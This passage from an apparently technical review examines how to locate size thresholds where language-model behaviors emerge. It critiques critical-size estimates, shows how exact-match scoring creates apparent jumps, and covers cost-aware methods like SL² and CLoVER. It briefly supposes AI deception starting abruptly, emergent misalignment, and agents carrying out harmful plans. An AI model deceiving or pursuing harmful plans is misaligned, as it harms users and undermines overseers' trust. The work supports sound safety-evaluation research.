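| Family | Models | Critical size (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 |
| Falcon | 3 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 4 | none found |
| Qwen3 | 5 | none found |

Some of these estimates have little support. The Falcon estimate is based on only two values of γ, from three models. OPT's estimated critical size is about that of its smallest model. If that were right, both scores would rise together through the rest of the family, but Amin reports a correlation of −0.43 between them across OPT.

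Amin also calls another family, OLMo, independent confirmation, because its TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1% between 1 and 7 billion parameters while its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points. But Amin had used OLMo's scores to calibrate the predicted boundary, so some of the match comes from the calibration. A score of 31.1% on 817 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points. The difference between two such scores could have a standard error of up to 2.3 points, which would make γ uncertain by about 0.16.

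### Size mixed with data and architecture

Comparing families adds another problem because their models differ in more than size. Suppose three models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, trained on unfiltered web text, each answer truthfully 40% of the time. Three others with 8, 16 and 32 billion parameters, trained on selected text, each answer truthfully 60% of the time. A curve through all six crosses 50% between 4 and 8 billion parameters, even though size has no effect within either group. Adding more models of the same two kinds would make this false boundary look more certain.

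In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open base models and predicted their benchmark scores, first from size and number of training tokens alone, then with details of architecture and data added. Adding these details improved the predictions by 3–28%, and models trained on a larger share of web text tended to be less truthful. These associations may not be causal, because developers who filter their data may also do other things differently.

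Amin agrees that training matters and treats it as a way to change the critical size. The main example is a coupling of 0.025 for Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.830 for Qwen3 at 1.7 billion. Amin attributes the change to better data but concedes that the comparison is "not a controlled ablation". These two numbers also measure how similar each model's internal activations are on reasoning and truthfulness prompts, rather than γ.

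Amin also finds that dividing both scores by the model's width, the length of its activation vectors, turns the negative correlations positive in all five families tested. The division alone can produce this reversal. For example, if width doubles at each step while HellaSwag scores rise from 30 to 40 to 50 and TruthfulQA scores fall from 30 to 27 to 24, dividing by width, with the smallest model's width counted as 1, gives 30, 20 and 12.5 for HellaSwag and 30, 13.5 and 6 for TruthfulQA. Both now fall, so they correlate positively. Amin acknowledges this risk and cites a separate measurement inside Pythia models as support.

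Pooling models from different families can also hide an abrupt switch within each family. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and 4,569 models on six others. They found no sharp transition on any benchmark. But if each family switched abruptly at its own size, and those sizes varied as much as Amin's do, the combined curve would rise gradually over a roughly sixtyfold range. Existing models can suggest a range of sizes to examine, but locating the switch requires a family with fixed data and architecture, such as Pythia, and more sizes near the switch than most families offer.

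### How a scoring rule creates a jump

Even in a well-controlled model family, an apparent jump may come from the scoring rule. Suppose five models of increasing size copy a 20-digit number, and each model has its own fixed chance of getting any digit right, independent of the other digits. The test counts an answer only if all 20 digits are right, so a model's expected score is its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the 20th power.

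| Model | Chance that a digit is right | Average number of digits right | Answers with all 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 11.8 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 69% | 13.8 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 79% | 15.8 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 89% | 17.8 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Accuracy per digit rises by 10 points at every step, but the last column stays near zero for three models and then jumps from 10% to 82%. The tipping point also depends on the length of the task: the score crosses 50% between models 4 and 5 with 20 digits, but between models 3 and 4 with 5 digits. A test of whether an agent carries out a harmful plan could show the same pattern if it counts only plans completed without an error.

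This is the core of a dispute that began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric might make these abilities only seem to appear suddenly. Scores such as exact match jumped even though the probability of each correct token improved smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, where possible, before claiming that an ability emerged suddenly.

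This kind of jump still matters to anyone who needs all 20 digits, but smaller models can help predict it. One way is to measure very low success rates directly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, *PassUntil*, which makes the probability of solving a task predictable from small models. In the example, model 1 succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so 100 attempts would almost certainly produce no successes, while a much longer test would show the start of the rise.

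### Jumps that remain

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes later work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once a model's training loss falls below a certain point. This tipping point remained when they used continuous metrics.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, separating runs that had learned the general method from runs that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous error score. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

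They saw a similar split in larger models. To avoid training these from scratch, they randomized the last layers of Qwen2.5 and continued training with 80 seeds per condition. When a tenth of the training data came from a multiple-choice exam, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, while others scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or above. Part of this split therefore reflects whether a copy learned the answer format, not how well it knew the subjects.

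In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked such jumps during training in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two checkpoints. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Copying attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one restored most of the missing performance, which is good evidence of a real change inside the model.

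This study also searched adaptively, by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints. That takes about eight tests per run, compared with 154 to test every checkpoint. Halving requires that models don't lose a skill after gaining it, and the researchers checked that they didn't. The tasks were simple skills with one correct token, so the results don't show that refusal or deception appears in the same way.

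If the chance that a run shows a behavior changes gradually with model size, one run per size gives an unreliable boundary. Suppose 20%, 50% and 80% of runs show the behavior at three increasing sizes. With one run at each, the experimenter will place the switch between the first two sizes 32% of the time and between the last two 32% of the time. In another 20% of cases, a smaller model will show the behavior and a larger one won't. The size at which half of all runs show the behavior is a more stable boundary, but finding it takes several seeds per size. Amin's intervals don't include the variation between runs.

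### Choosing runs by gain per unit of cost

Developers face a related choice when they fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a large model's loss from smaller training runs. A common form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss and the other five letters besides N and D are numbers to estimate. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, treat the choice of runs as an adaptive search with prices. Their method, SL², starts with a set of the cheapest runs and then repeats a cycle:

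1. It fits the formula from 64 different starting points. Several distinct fits may match the small runs about equally well but predict different losses for large models.
2. For every run not yet chosen, it estimates how much the result would reduce the uncertainty of predictions for the large models of interest. This uncertainty has two parts: the error within each fit, V₁, and the disagreement between fits, V₂.
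3. It picks the affordable run with the highest score, adds the result and fits again.

The acquisition rule is

score = (expected reduction in V₁ + expected reduction in V₂) / c^0.4

where c is the cost of the run. Under this rule, a run that costs 100 times as much as another must offer more than 100^0.4 ≈ 6.3 times the expected reduction to be chosen. With an exponent of 1, it would have to offer more than 100 times as much, and the search would buy mostly small runs. With an exponent of 0, cost would not matter, and a few large runs could use up the budget. Li and colleagues tried both extremes. Ignoring cost did badly on the smallest budget, and an exponent of 1 did worse than 0.4 on all three budgets.

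The researchers tested SL² on recorded runs for eight tasks, such as choosing a learning rate or the size of a model's vocabulary, with 65 formulas in all. The budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of the cost of all available runs, or 20%, 35% and 50% for two tasks on which the runs cost similar amounts. The table gives the accuracy of predictions for the large models, averaged over the eight tasks. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The researchers counted any score below −1 as −1.

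| How the method chose runs | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| At random, favoring cheap runs | −0.32 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| To estimate the formula's numbers (D-optimal) | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| To predict large models, from one fit (V-optimal) | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

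Most of the improvement comes from targeting the large models, which the V-optimal rule also does. Keeping several fits adds at most 0.04. Choosing the cheapest runs is the worst strategy at every budget, even though it yields the most data.

Fitting the formulas to all the runs gave an average of only 0.71, less than SL² achieved with its largest budget. None of the formulas is exactly right, and many small runs can pull a fit away from the trend among large ones. Scores varied widely between tasks, with SL² reaching 0.98 on vocabulary size but only 0.22 on learning rate and batch size.

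Small runs also save less than their price suggests. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law with 4 configurations per size, and needed 256 per size for an accurate one. At 34 million parameters, 256 runs cost a quarter as much as one run at a billion parameters.

### Aiming at a boundary

A smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee smooth behavior. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Li and colleagues excluded a task with U-shaped curves because the available formulas fitted it badly even with all the data. Amin's truthfulness scores would raise the same problem. Li and colleagues also warn that SL² may be unreliable when an abrupt change, such as a sudden start of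 deception, is neither visible in the small runs nor part of the formula.

To find a behavioral boundary, the score would have to favor tests that help show which side of the threshold a model is on, as in level-set estimation, while still accounting for cost. *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources* (Marques, Lam and Willcox, 2018) introduced such a rule. At each setting, a surrogate model gives the probabilities that the true value lies below, within or above a narrow band around the threshold. The entropy of these three probabilities, averaged over all settings, measures how uncertain the boundary is. The rule picks the test with the largest expected reduction in this average entropy per unit of cost.

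The CLoVER method can also use tests that take fewer resources but give biased results. It models the true function with one Gaussian process and the bias of each of these tests with a separate one. In one example, a true test took 1 unit of resources and two biased versions took 0.01 and 0.001. CLoVER located the boundary using a median of 18.1 units, compared with 38.0 using true tests only. The functions in this example were smooth and free of noise.

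If an experimenter varies both the size of a language model and something else, such as the share of risky examples in the training data, small models could make the search cheaper. The experimenter would use small models to map the boundary along the second variable, and a few large ones to learn how far the boundary shifts with size. This would fail if the shift changed abruptly with size, and the evidence on whether size affects emergent misalignment is mixed.

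A formula for the behavior would also need a term for a switch of unknown position and steepness, as well as a version without that term. Each step of the search would involve a choice between training a model of a new size and retraining a size already tested with a different random seed. Nobody appears to have tested such a design.

Cost also changes the best order of tests on a single axis. Suppose an experimenter can train models with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 billion parameters, and the smallest costs 1 unit. Each doubling in size multiplies the cost by four, so the largest costs 4,096 units. The table compares halving with testing upward from the smallest size until the behavior appears, with one run per size.

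| Smallest model that shows the behavior | Cost of working upward | Cost of halving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 21 | 84 |
| 16 billion | 341 | 1,344 |
| 64 billion | 5,461 | 5,184 |

Halving uses three runs each time, but it may train a model far larger than necessary. Working up from the smallest model adds at most about a third to the cost of the last run. It also avoids creating a large model with the behavior when a smaller one would have been enough to detect it.

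### What small models cannot reveal

Small runs can give warning of some kinds of jump but not others. In the digit-copying example, accuracy per digit rises long before accuracy on complete answers, so the trend is visible in small models. If a behavior appears in a few runs before it becomes common, an experimenter may be able to detect it by training many small models. Suppose 0.5% of models with 34 million parameters show the behavior. For the price of one billion-parameter run, an experimenter could train 1,024 of them and have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one case.

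But below some minimum size, the behavior may not appear in any run. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, single-layer models never learned the general method, however wide they were, so training more seeds at that depth would only have produced more failures.

Small runs can be almost as uninformative when the curve is steep. Suppose the log-odds of a behavior rise by 10 with each tenfold increase in size and reach zero at 30 billion parameters. A model with 10 billion would show the behavior in 0.8% of answers, and one with 3 billion in 0.005%. Forty answers from the smaller model would almost certainly contain no examples of the behavior, the same result as if it never appeared at any size. An acquisition rule that included both possibilities would assign almost no value to further small runs and select a large one. A rule whose formula didn't allow for an abrupt change would keep selecting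 small runs, and its predictions that large models are safe would become more confident.
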